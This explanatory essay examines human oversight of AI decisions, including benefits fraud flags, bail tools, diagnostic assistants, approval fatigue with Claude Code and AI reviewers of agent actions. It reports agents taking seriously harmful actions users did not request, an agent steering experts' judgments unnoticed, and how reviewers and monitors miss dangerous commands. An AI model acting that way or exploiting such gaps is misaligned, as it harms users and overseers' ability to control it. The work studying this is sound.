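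An officer who opened that file would have seen the date the job ended. This step made the old process slow, and removing it let the department go from about 20,000 checks a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Much of the work passed to the people under suspicion, who now had to find the evidence that officers used to collect.

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was not lawful. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023. It also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the averaging might not be lawful.

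Having a human in the loop would not necessarily have prevented this. If officers had spent only a few seconds on each approval, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did, nearly all the letters would have gone out anyway. The old process protected people because somebody had the job of finding out what they had really earned. An average could be a reason to start that inquiry, but it could not establish a person's actual earnings.

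### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, its human operator may take the blame despite having had little control over it. The operator then protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

In March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board investigated and found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also kept the car's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off whenever its own computer was driving,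 and had reduced the crew from two people to one.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 there was no basis for charging the company. They charged the woman behind the wheel with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. Elish's account closely fits how criminal punishment was assigned in this case.

The term "crumple zone" describes where the punishment landed better than it describes how much control the operator had. She had a brake pedal, and according to the investigators she was looking at her phone. The Safety Board named her inattention as the probable cause, which seems fair. But it also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the complacency that people develop when they watch a machine that nearly always works. The operator was partly responsible for failing at a job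 that people are known to do badly, while the company that designed the job faced no criminal penalty.

In the insurance cases, by contrast, patients have sued Cigna itself, although a doctor's name appears on the refusal letter. Managers also tracked on a monthly scorecard how many PxDx cases each doctor cleared. Cigna's defence depends partly on saying that the doctors reviewed and approved the refusals, so their signatures could protect the company even if nobody blames them personally.

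An institution can make this less likely by recording the decisions of the people who control a system and holding them responsible for those decisions. At the benefits agency, a named official would sign each change to the cutoff, along with an estimate of how many valid claims it will stop. Another would sign the staffing plan, which would state how many minutes it allows per claim. If an officer misses a wrong flag, an investigator can see whether she had half an hour to check it or one minute.

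## Reviewing drafts, summaries and the actions of AI agents

An officer with half an hour can check a flag against a payslip. A summary of the whole case is harder to check, because she also has to look for facts it omits.

A language model can do more than produce a risk score. It can go through the file, pick out the evidence, set out the options and write the reasons for the decision letter. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewers of a score had a single output to verify, while a long text often has no single correct version to compare it with. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) gives the example of a recruiter who makes the final choice of candidate, but only from an AI-generated shortlist.

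### A fact missing from the summary

Suppose the benefits agency's AI flags a housing claim and a language model summarises the 40-page file. The officer reads in the summary that the claimant earns €1,400 a month, that €6,000 arrived in her account in March, and that she did not report it. Each statement is true and links to the right page. The rules treat unexplained payments as income, so the officer stops the claim. But the summary omits the letter on page 31 from an insurer, which paid the €6,000 for furniture ruined by a burst pipe. The rules do not count such compensation as income, so the claim was valid.

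The officer's decision was reasonable given the summary, but wrong given the full file. Links work well for checking a flag, but they could not help her here because none of them led to page 31. A reviewer who checks every statement in a summary against its source will find invented facts but not omitted ones.

Suppose the summaries of the agency's 1,700 flagged claims omit a decisive fact 3 percent of the time, and each omission leads an officer to stop a valid claim. That makes 51 wrong stops, which cost €204,000. If officers instead spent 20 minutes reading each file, they would need about 567 hours, or €28,000 of their time. Reading the files would pay for itself if it prevented eight of the 51 mistakes. But if the agency bought the summaries to save those 20 minutes per file, reading the files would eliminate that saving.

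Asking the claimant where the €6,000 came from might take only five minutes. The agency could also have a second model list any facts in the file that favour the claimant but are missing from the summary. This would take even less staff time, but the second model might leave out the same letter.

An officer who has to write a refusal herself may notice that she can't think of a good reason for it, which is a sign that the refusal is wrong. If she starts from a fluent AI draft, she loses that warning.

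### Experts who adopted an agent's preferences

A model can also steer a decision when none of the options is wrong. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) measured this using Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, which also published the study. The researchers recruited 50 professionals experienced in estimating cause and effect from data. Each used the agent for about an hour to analyse records from an invented farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end an advisory service for its farms.

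The analysis involved four choices with two defensible options each. For example, participants had to decide whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost, and whether to weight all farms equally or give larger producers more weight. Participants did not know that a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

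Across the four analytical choices, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Even those who had already taken a position switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed with them. The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance, but the earlier choices had already largely determined the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the preferences assigned to the agent for the four choices correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time.

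When participants later explained their choices, 77 percent repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer, and just over half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

The 15 percent figure shows that a written justification is a poor record of how much an AI contributed. Someone explaining why she measured yield per hectare will normally give a reason for it without saying who suggested it, so the others may still have been aware of the agent's influence. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or simply went along. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, adds that asking people how much they relied on AI also gives an incomplete picture.

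The over-reliance rate cannot measure this kind of influence, because neither option was wrong. The agent may even have improved the work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55 percent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6 percent of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An agency that tracked only errors and hours would see an improvement, and would not notice that the agent was making most of the judgment calls.

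The study is limited because it used one task with artificial data and participants who were new to the subject. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The coin flip decided only between two versions of the agent, so the study can't show that an agent is more persuasive than a colleague who speaks first and argues for one side. The agent did speak first on 77 percent of the decisions, and on 39 percent participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

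An ordinary agent isn't told to favour a side, but it may still have preferences. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it made the same five choices in 91 percent of runs. This matters when many staff use the same model. Suppose the benefits agency's rules do not say whether two adult siblings who share a flat form one household. Twenty officers would probably disagree, and managers would see that the rule needs clarifying. If all 20 start from drafts by the same model, they may settle the question the same way without anyone having decided it.

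Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents give the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view first. They also advise organisations to identify which decisions need independent judgment and set aside time for them.

### Two trials in the consulting room

In earlier experiments, the physicians misled by an AI's diagnoses read a finished case and recommendation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that listens while the doctor and patient talk. Thirteen family doctors from Madrid's regional health service held 260 voice consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In 140 of these, selected at random, the doctor saw a changing list of possible diagnoses, along with suggested questions and examinations. The assistant could therefore influence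 both which evidence the doctor collected and what she concluded from it.

Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses per patient. They included the right one in 75 percent of consultations with the assistant and 65 percent without it. Their first diagnosis was right 56 percent of the time with the assistant and 51 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

To measure over-reliance, the researchers also ran the assistant in the other 120 consultations but hid its suggestions from the doctors. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it put the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (57 percent), compared with 19 of 47 (40 percent) among doctors who could not. Most of the agreement with wrong suggestions would probably have happened even if the doctors had not seen them.

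The remaining difference of about 17 points is the sign of over-reliance, but it is uncertain, with a plausible range from 3 points in the other direction to 37 points. The cases were deliberately difficult, and the assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 38 percent of them. Doctors in both groups also had to work without looking anything up, so the assistant might help less in normal practice. The paper lists Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, among its affiliations.

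A larger trial with real patients found no sign that doctors copied from an AI. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals to see a specialist as usual or to talk to a chatbot first, with or without help from staff. The chatbot questioned patients for about three and a half minutes, then wrote a report with their history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot on their own and 4.4 minutes for those who had not used it.

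Tao and colleagues then trained a program to distinguish doctors' notes written after a chatbot report from notes written without one, and it did no better than chance. The two sets of notes also did not differ significantly in their numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

The trial provides good evidence that doctors did not copy text from the report, but it was designed to prevent copying. Doctors read the report on the patient's phone and spent an average of 15 seconds on it. The evidence about whether the report influenced them is much weaker, because a doctor could accept a suggested diagnosis and write it down in her usual words. In roughly a quarter to a third of cases, the doctor's notes also had no entry to compare with the report. Of the 72 doctors who found the chatbot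 useful for their decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions as one of its most valuable features, so the suggestions probably had some effect. The trial also did not test what doctors did when a report was wrong.

The two trials may not conflict. The Madrid doctors could see the assistant's suggestions throughout, and the researchers looked specifically at cases where the assistant was wrong. The Chinese doctors glanced at the chatbot's report beforehand, and the researchers looked for any general difference in their notes. If the chatbot usually suggested what the doctor would have decided anyway, the notes would look the same however much the doctor relied on it. The sign of over-reliance in Madrid may also be due to chance.

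The benefits agency could borrow a method from each trial. It could stop officers from pasting a summary into the decision letter, so that they have to give their reasons in their own words. It could also produce summaries for a random share of claims without showing them to the officers. If officers are much more likely to reach the conclusion a summary points to when they can see it, the summary is influencing them.

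### The arithmetic of approvals

An *AI agent* carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as databases and email. The benefits agency might give an agent a claim and let it look up records, write to the employer and prepare the payment. The agency could keep a human in the loop by requiring an officer to approve each step.

Suppose one officer supervises several agents that together send her 120 requests an hour. If a proper check takes two minutes, she can check 30 and has to approve the other 90 more or less unread. Unless she can tell which requests are suspicious, a harmful one has at most a one-in-four chance of getting a proper check.

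If one request in 2,000 is harmful and she reviews requests for six hours a day, she will see a harmful one about every three working days. Over 200 working days she will handle 144,000 requests, 72 of them harmful, and will catch at most about 18 of those 72.

A perfect supervisor would catch all 72 and still approve 99.95 percent of the requests, so a high approval rate, like the lender's 99 percent agreement, doesn't by itself show that people have stopped paying attention.

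In manual mode, Anthropic's agent Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or connect to the network (Anthropic, *Choose a permission mode*). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users approved 93 percent of these requests. The company calls the result *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, gives a newer figure of 97 percent.

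Vonk contrasts this with plans, which set out what the agent intends to do. Users rejected 39 percent of plans. People seem to use their judgment when a question is worth thinking about, though they may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they see a danger.

Anthropic also tested how often people notice a harmful request. 量子位's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏* reports that 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the requests, and only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. At 5 percent, the agency's officer would catch about four of the year's 72 harmful requests.

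The testers worked in an environment built for the experiment and may have assumed that nothing real was at stake, so people might be more careful at work. That assumption is a weaker explanation for the decline during a session, which looks like fatigue.

In Claude Code's *auto mode*, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent. Of these, testers had approved 800. Testers stopped only six commands that the model had let through, so requiring both approvals would have raised the total to 943 while keeping all the interruptions to ask users for approval. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers.

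These are a developer's figures about its own product, and an obviously dangerous command is probably the easiest kind for a model to recognise. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not clearly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with human approval, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the kind of work may also have differed between the two.

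### Whether agents weaken their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies now build agents undermines the human oversight that makes the agents acceptable. They say agents need supervision while they work, because developers can't test every sequence of actions in advance and a finished result may not reveal a harmful step. So a person has to follow the agent's plan, the tools it uses and the consequences of each action, usually while trying to do her own work. Current interfaces give her a stream of technical detail and a button to approve the next step.

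They add that this arrangement gets worse with use. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", in which operators get less practice as a system does more, and so are less prepared for the rare cases when they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues believe the same is happening with agents, and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer".

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success and use it to train or evaluate their systems. If tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, training will reward confident, simplified plans that are easy to skim. Those plans make the next user less likely to look closely.

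The evidence for fatigue is stronger than the evidence for lasting loss of skill. The decline in Anthropic's experiment happened within a single session, and a tired reviewer may recover after a break. For longer-term effects, Mitchell and colleagues rely on research about other kinds of automation, developers' accounts of their own work, and early studies, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The colonoscopy studies, which measured skill directly, had conflicting results. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which people who got direct answers from an AI came to rely on it more, then had trouble detecting even obvious errors. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk and do not show it happening.

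Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent's user has to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but say these would not solve the problem, because a tired person may not read them and no interface can fix a workload that is too heavy. They also respond to people who expect better-aligned AI to make oversight unnecessary. They say this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, while laws and safety policies require oversight now.

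Many of the proposed remedies resemble those for other AI advice, such as having people record their own judgment before seeing the AI's output, but others are more specific to agents. Developers can specify which actions an agent may take without approval, let it complete a logical unit of work before asking for a review, and have software check anything that needs no judgment. Employers can rotate people between tasks, share long sessions among several reviewers, and make sure reviewers do not benefit from approving the work. They can also plant errors in the work and give a reviewer who misses them a break or more training.

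Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether reviews get quicker while the approval rate stays the same. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may turn the measure into a target. An officer who knew her manager was timing her could leave each request open for a minute without reviewing it.

### Reviewing limits, samples and outcomes

If people catch so few harmful requests, an agency could stop asking them to approve individual actions and instead limit what an agent can do, inspect a sample of its work and measure the results. Auto mode moves in this direction, and Mitchell and colleagues propose some remedies that do too. They disagree with supporters of full automation mainly about whether people still need to watch an agent while it works.

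Reducing the number of requests would help the officer more than improving her concentration. Suppose the agency asks her to approve only the agents' most consequential actions, and requests fall from 120 an hour to 12, giving her five minutes for each. If those requests include 60 of the year's 72 harmful actions and she catches half of those 60, she stops 30, compared with at most 18 before.

Sampling works best for frequent errors. If an agent puts the wrong deadline in 1 percent of its letters, an officer who reads 300 random letters has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one mistake, and the agency can then correct all the affected letters. But a sample of 5 percent of the year's 144,000 actions would include only three or four of the 72 harmful ones, and the officer would find them after the agent had acted. To prevent rare, serious mistakes, the agency needs to limit what the agent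 can do, such as by blocking it from changing a claimant's bank account.

Limits have gaps too, because the agency can only forbid what it has thought of. An agent allowed to write letters and update addresses could send a claimant's medical details to an ex-partner without breaking any rule about letters or addresses. An automatic reviewer may catch some of these cases, but 110 of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment got past both the reviewer and the testers.

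The agency could combine the approaches according to how much harm an action can do and whether the agency can reverse it:

| Agent's action | Review |
|---|---|
| Look up a record | No approval, but the agent can open only records connected to the claim |
| Write to an employer or claimant | An automatic check before sending, and an officer reads a random sample |
| Pay a claim below a set amount | An officer reviews the day's payments together before the money leaves |
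| Stop or refuse a claim | An officer reads the file, contacts the claimant and decides |

The agency would also have to choose its outcome measures carefully, since counting successful appeals misses the people who never appeal. Spatola warns that agencies may measure speed and productivity while their staff become less vigilant. An agent that closes claims faster would do well on those measures even if it closed the wrong ones.

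## Testing the combined decision and monitoring it in use

The benefits agency needs to know whether its officers make better decisions with the AI than without it, and it can't learn this from the AI's accuracy alone. Suppose the AI is right on 90 percent of claims and officers working alone are right on 85 percent. If officers using the AI reject 2 percent of its right recommendations and follow 30 percent of its wrong ones, they get 95 percent of claims right. If they use the same software but reject 12 percent of its right recommendations and follow 70 percent of its wrong ones, they get only 82 percent right, which is worse than working alone.

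### Four tests, in order

The cheapest test is to run the AI on claims the agency has already decided. The agency has to compare the AI's answers with what investigators found, because the old decisions may be wrong. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that trained a program on its past admissions in the 1980s. The program learned the selectors' bias against women and people with an immigrant background. Anyone who checked it against those past admissions would have thought it accurate. Old claims also predate any recent change to the rules or the form, and the vendor may have trained the model on some of them. The agency has good reason to stop if the AI does poorly on past claims, but should treat a good result only as grounds for further testing.

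In *silent running*, the AI scores live claims but the officers who decide them don't see the scores. The agency learns how many flags to expect each week and whether the data arrive correctly. If it also investigates a random sample of the claims, it learns how accurate both the AI and the officers are on current work. Because nobody acts on the scores, the test can't harm a claimant, but it also can't show how officers would respond to the scores.

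A randomised trial can measure how the AI's output affects the accuracy of officers' decisions. The agency could randomly choose which claims arrive with the output, then have investigators check the decisions without knowing which claims had it. If investigators check 1,000 claims from each group, and officers get about nine in ten right, the agency can measure the difference in accuracy to within about 2.6 percentage points. The Swedish mammography trial used the same principle to compare two whole screening procedures.

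Few trials of people making decisions with an algorithm's help take place in real workplaces. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 such trials. In 206 of them, people worked on laboratory tasks or written cases.

The last test is a staged rollout, in which the agency introduces the system one office at a time. This can reveal practical problems that a small trial misses, such as the poor connection to patient records that discouraged British doctors from using the AI stethoscope. If managers start with the keenest offices, though, the early results will make the system look better than it is. Choosing the order at random avoids this and lets the agency fairly compare offices that have the system with those still waiting for it.

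### Outcomes that nobody sees

A court never sees how the people it jailed or released on bail would have behaved if it had released them without bail. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, and it is why the earlier bail studies relied on outcomes in cases decided by lenient judges.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a team that includes the statistician Kosuke Imai, found a way around this. They let chance decide which hearings come with the AI's recommendation. The two groups then contain, on average, the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released without bail. These invented figures for 1,000 hearings in each group show why that helps:

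| | Judge without the AI | Judge with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No bail, stayed out of trouble | 600 | 605 |
| No bail, got into trouble | 150 | 135 |
| Bail, would have stayed out of trouble without it | Unknown | Unknown, but 5 fewer |
| Bail, would have got into trouble without it | Unknown | Unknown, but 15 more |

If five more people in the second group went free and behaved well, five fewer people who would have behaved well had to post bail. Fifteen fewer people went free and got into trouble. The judge therefore made 20 fewer mistakes per 1,000 hearings with the AI, even though nobody knows the total number of mistakes in either group.

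The method assumes that the AI affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This assumption would fail if judges told defendants about their scores and this frightened some of them into turning up for court.

The estimate of how the AI would do alone is less exact, because the AI doesn't decide any of the cases. When the AI recommends release and the judge imposes bail, nobody learns whether the AI was right. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate the best and worst results the AI could have had in those cases, so they get a range instead of a single figure.

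### A risk score that changed decisions but not outcomes

The researchers used this method on a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw the tool's risk scores and recommendation at a randomly chosen half of bail hearings. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the cases in the trial.

The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendations in 75.5 percent of cases with the tool and 69.9 percent without it. The tool had some influence on who had to post bail, but the judge imposed cash bail on about a quarter of people in both groups, and the error rate did not change significantly for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

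Following the tool in every case would probably have been worse than letting the judge decide alone, because more people would have had to post bail unnecessarily. The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an older language model, and its recommendations were too harsh in the same way.

This seems to conflict with the bail studies in which algorithms did better than most judges, possibly because those studies compared judges and algorithms at the same release rate. In Dane County, the tool recommended bail for about 36 percent of people, while the judge imposed it on about 25 percent. Most people would have stayed out of trouble without bail, so a harsher rule makes more mistakes even if it ranks people by risk equally well. The result also depends on how much each mistake matters. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better than the tool only if an unnecessary bail order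 counts as at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the final report on the whole trial, followed people for two years after the last hearings in 2019. Among people with the second-highest risk score for new crime, judges released 45 percent without cash bail when they saw the tool's output and 58 percent when they did not. But across all risk scores, 28 percent of people whose judge had the tool were involved in new criminal activity, compared with 27 percent of the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness either.

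Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The tool may not have been good at telling high-risk people from low-risk ones in Dane County. Bail may also have had little effect on behavior, since they estimate that it would deter only about 5 percent of people from misconduct. If so, even perfect predictions would have changed few outcomes. The error rate that Ben-Michael and colleagues used can't reveal this problem, because it counts bail as the right decision for anyone who would have offended without it, including people who would have offended even with it. An institution should therefore check that its decisions affect the outcome before it spends years testing advice about them.

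### Why the first week is a poor guide

Officers may check a new system's advice carefully at first and later accept it without checking, or they may start out sceptical and gradually learn where the advice is reliable. Only 51 of the 274 trials in the review examined such changes.

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that an institution should estimate. Suppose the benefits agency could measure four groups of officers in the same month, with these invented results:

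| Officers' experience of the AI | Claims decided correctly |
|---|---|
| Never used it | 85% |
| Using it for the first time | 90% |
| Have used it for six months | 87% |
| Used it for six months, then lost it | 82% |

The *immediate effect* is the 5 points officers gain on first use. The *habituation effect* is the 3 points they lose as they get used to the AI. The *global effect* is the sum of the two, a gain of 2 points, which is what the agency gets by keeping the system. A trial that ended after a week might have measured a gain of 5 points. The *skilling effect* compares officers who lost the AI with those who never had it, a comparison the colonoscopy studies lacked. Here it is a loss of 3 points.

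The right remedy depends on whether each effect helps or harms decisions. If the immediate effect is harmful and habituation helps, officers need practice before they handle real claims. If the benefit fades, the agency could retrain officers or show the AI's advice on fewer claims. It would also have to interview them to find out why the benefit faded, because they may be following the AI too readily or starting to ignore it.

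Randomising individual claims, as Dane County did with hearings, can't separate these effects, because each officer sees the AI's output on some claims and not on others. What she learns from the AI may affect her decisions without it, and she never gets used to having it all the time. Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some officers always have the AI, some never do, and the rest start or stop using it at different times. With five time periods there are ten such patterns, so the agency would have only two officers for each. In simulations of growing automation bias, the design needed about 175 people to estimate the average global effect more accurately than randomising individual decisions when past use of the AI strongly affected later decisions, and about 3,700 when the effect was weak.

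An agency with 20 officers could run a simpler test. Ten randomly chosen officers would use the AI for six months while the other ten worked without it, and then the groups would swap for a week. Comparing that week with the one before would give a rough estimate of all four effects. With only ten officers per group, a couple of unusually good ones could distort the result. If the vendor updates the model partway through, the figures from before and after the update apply to different systems.

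### What to watch after launch

Once every officer has the AI, the agency needs a control group to tell whether the AI still helps. It could randomly select 5 percent of claims, or 500 a year, for officers to decide without the AI's output. This would also give officers some practice in working alone.

**Agreement and override rates** are easy to collect but hard to interpret. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI*, a guide for organisations, treats an override rate consistently below 5 percent as a possible sign that people are approving advice without reviewing it, but acknowledges that the AI may be very accurate. It suggests comparing the rate with an early baseline. If officers override half as many flags as they did in the first month, and audits find just as many false flags as before, the officers are probably checking less carefully.

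**Differences between groups.** The agency needs to examine the system's flags and the officers' decisions together for each group. Suppose 900 of the 9,000 valid claims come from foreign-born claimants, and the system wrongly flags 180 of these (20 percent) and 720 of the other 8,100 (about 9 percent). If officers overturn 60 percent of the false flags on foreign-born claimants and 80 percent of the rest, they wrongly stop 8 percent of valid claims in the first group and 1.8 percent in the second. Valid claims from foreign-born claimants are a little over twice as likely as others to be flagged, but 4.5 times as likely to be stopped after officers review the flags. An agency that tracked only the share of all false flags overturned, 76 percent, would miss this difference.

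*Drift* is a change in the cases or the data that makes a model less accurate. The agency can watch for it without waiting for outcomes, by tracking how many claims the system flags each week and how many fields arrive blank. If the share of flagged claims suddenly rose from 17 to 25 percent, it would be worth investigating the same day. In Allegheny County, regularly counting zeros might have revealed that the child-welfare tool was missing families' histories. But if people learn which answers avoid a flag, the flag rate may stay steady while fraud increases.

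**Appeals.** Appeal results can make decisions look worse or better than they are. The attentive reviewers described earlier stop 860 flagged claims a year, 180 of them valid. Suppose 30 claimants appeal and 24 win. The 80 percent success rate is far higher than the share of all stops that were wrong, which is 21 percent. Counting only the 24 successful appeals understates the errors, because another 156 people lost valid claims and did not win an appeal. Reviewing a random sample of the stops that nobody appealed would give a more accurate figure.

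**Random audits of unflagged claims** can reveal how many improper claims both the system and the officers missed, but only if the sample is large enough. San Francisco's sheriff checked a sample of the city's pretrial risk assessments for accuracy, and the Superior Court of California (2026) objected that it covered only 0.27 percent of the 8,134 assessments from 2025. That is about 22 assessments, which gave a margin of error of 20 to 21 percentage points. The court noted that samples of 300 to 400 are typical for populations in the thousands.

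Even a sample of 300 may be too small to measure rare errors. If investigators find seven improper claims among 300 unflagged ones, the true share could plausibly be about 1 to 5 percent, so between 80 and 400 of the 8,300 unflagged claims could be improper. The system flags 800 improper claims, so it could be catching between 67 and 91 percent of all improper claims. The agency still couldn't tell whether the vendor's figure of 80 percent was right.

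### Planting errors to test the reviewers

Audits take time, and they can't show how officers would handle a kind of error that hasn't come up lately. The agency can test this by adding *seeded errors*, cases where the AI output is known to be wrong, to the normal workload. The AI and reviewers together cost less than staff alone only if the reviewers catch more than 60 percent of false flags.

Suppose the agency plants 50 false flags and officers catch 40, or 80 percent. The 95 percent interval for their true catch rate is approximately *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share they catch and *n* is the number of planted flags. Here it runs from about 69 to 91 percent, entirely above the 60 percent break-even rate, so the officers pass. If they catch 33, or 66 percent, the interval runs from about 53 to 79 percent. Their true rate could then be below break-even, so the agency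 can't yet rely on them.

With 50 planted flags, officers need to catch at least 37 to pass. Officers who catch 75 percent on average would fail more than a third of the time by chance. With 200 planted flags, the pass mark would be 134, and the same officers would fail less than 1 percent of the time. Each flag takes half an hour to review, so the larger test would take 100 hours and cost €5,000, which is modest compared with what inattentive review costs the agency.

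An officer who overturned every flag would catch all the planted errors. The 60 percent break-even assumes that officers overturn no more than 15 percent of true flags. To check this, the agency also has to plant some true flags or investigate a sample of the unplanted flags that officers overturn.

Airports have tested baggage screeners in a similar way for years. A system called *threat image projection* inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows her whether the threat was an inserted image. If it was, she checks the bag again with the inserted image removed.

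Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted threat images that 728 screeners saw over four years at a European airport. Screeners who found more of the planted threats were also more likely to find real objects that testers tried to smuggle past them, so scores on planted images are a useful measure of detection. But the screeners found a smaller share of the smuggled objects than of the planted images. People probably catch a smaller share of real errors than their scores on planted cases suggest.

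The agency also can't learn much about an individual officer from a few seeded errors. Buser and colleagues found that an airport needs about 100 images per screener for a minimally reliable score, and on average 214 to reach the standard they recommend when the result has consequences for the screener. An officer at the agency sees only 85 flags a year. The agency can use seeded errors to judge the review process as a whole, but it would be unfair to discipline an officer for missing two out of three.

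People may also recognise the planted cases. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged that 34 percent contained visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Benefits officers could become suspicious of a claimant with no previous correspondence. The agency could copy old claims that the system wrongly flagged, change the names and dates, and have a colleague answer if the officer phones the claimant. It should replace the cases regularly, because staff will start to remember them.

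Planting errors can also change how people work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search for a letter T among L shapes. Only one display in ten contained a T. Students found more of the real Ts when the researchers mixed in extra displays with a planted T and told them afterwards that it had been there. When students looked for two different letters, the benefit was mainly for the letter the researchers planted more often.

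Planting test cases could help officers who check unflagged claims, because only about 2 percent of those claims are improper and people tend to miss things they seldom see. However, if an agency planted only claims with misread payslips, officers might get better at spotting those but no better at spotting mistakes about who lives in the household. The test results would also stop being a good guide if the agency stopped planting cases.

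The main ethical objections are that seeded errors deceive staff and could harm claimants. The agency can reduce the deception by telling officers that it plants cases, though not which ones, and revealing each one soon after they decide it. The airport screeners also knew about the monitoring. To protect claimants, the agency should plant whole invented claims instead of attaching false flags to real ones. A false flag on a real claim would be more realistic, but a family could lose its rent money if someone forgot to remove the flag.

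### When to suspend the system

The agency should write its stop rules before launch, when nobody yet has to defend a failing system. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as comparing a system's behaviour with benchmarks such as performance thresholds set in advance. The agency might adopt rules like these:

| What monitoring shows | Who acts | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The share of claims flagged moves outside 14 to 20 percent, or a data field goes blank | The manager responsible for the system | Switches off the affected flags the same day |
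| Reviewers fail a test with 200 seeded errors | The compliance officer | Suspends all flags until reviewers pass a new test |
| Wrong stops are more than twice as common in one group, and chance is an unlikely explanation | The compliance officer | Suspends the type of flag responsible |
| Audits show higher costs than in the control group for two quarters in a row | The head of the agency | Withdraws the system |

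Setting the exact numbers takes judgment, because strict limits will sometimes shut down a working system and loose ones will leave claimants exposed to a faulty one. The agency can be fairly strict, since suspending the system causes it little trouble as long as it has a fallback.

To be able to suspend the AI, an agency needs to keep enough officers who can decide claims without it. ThinkTech recommends switching the AI off every quarter to check that staff can manage the full workload. If an agency has cut its staff to pay for the system, a manager who wants to suspend it will face a growing backlog of claims and may leave it running. During a short interruption, the benefits agency could instead pay claims as they arrive and investigate a sample, since paying every claim costs slightly less than its officers' unaided decisions.

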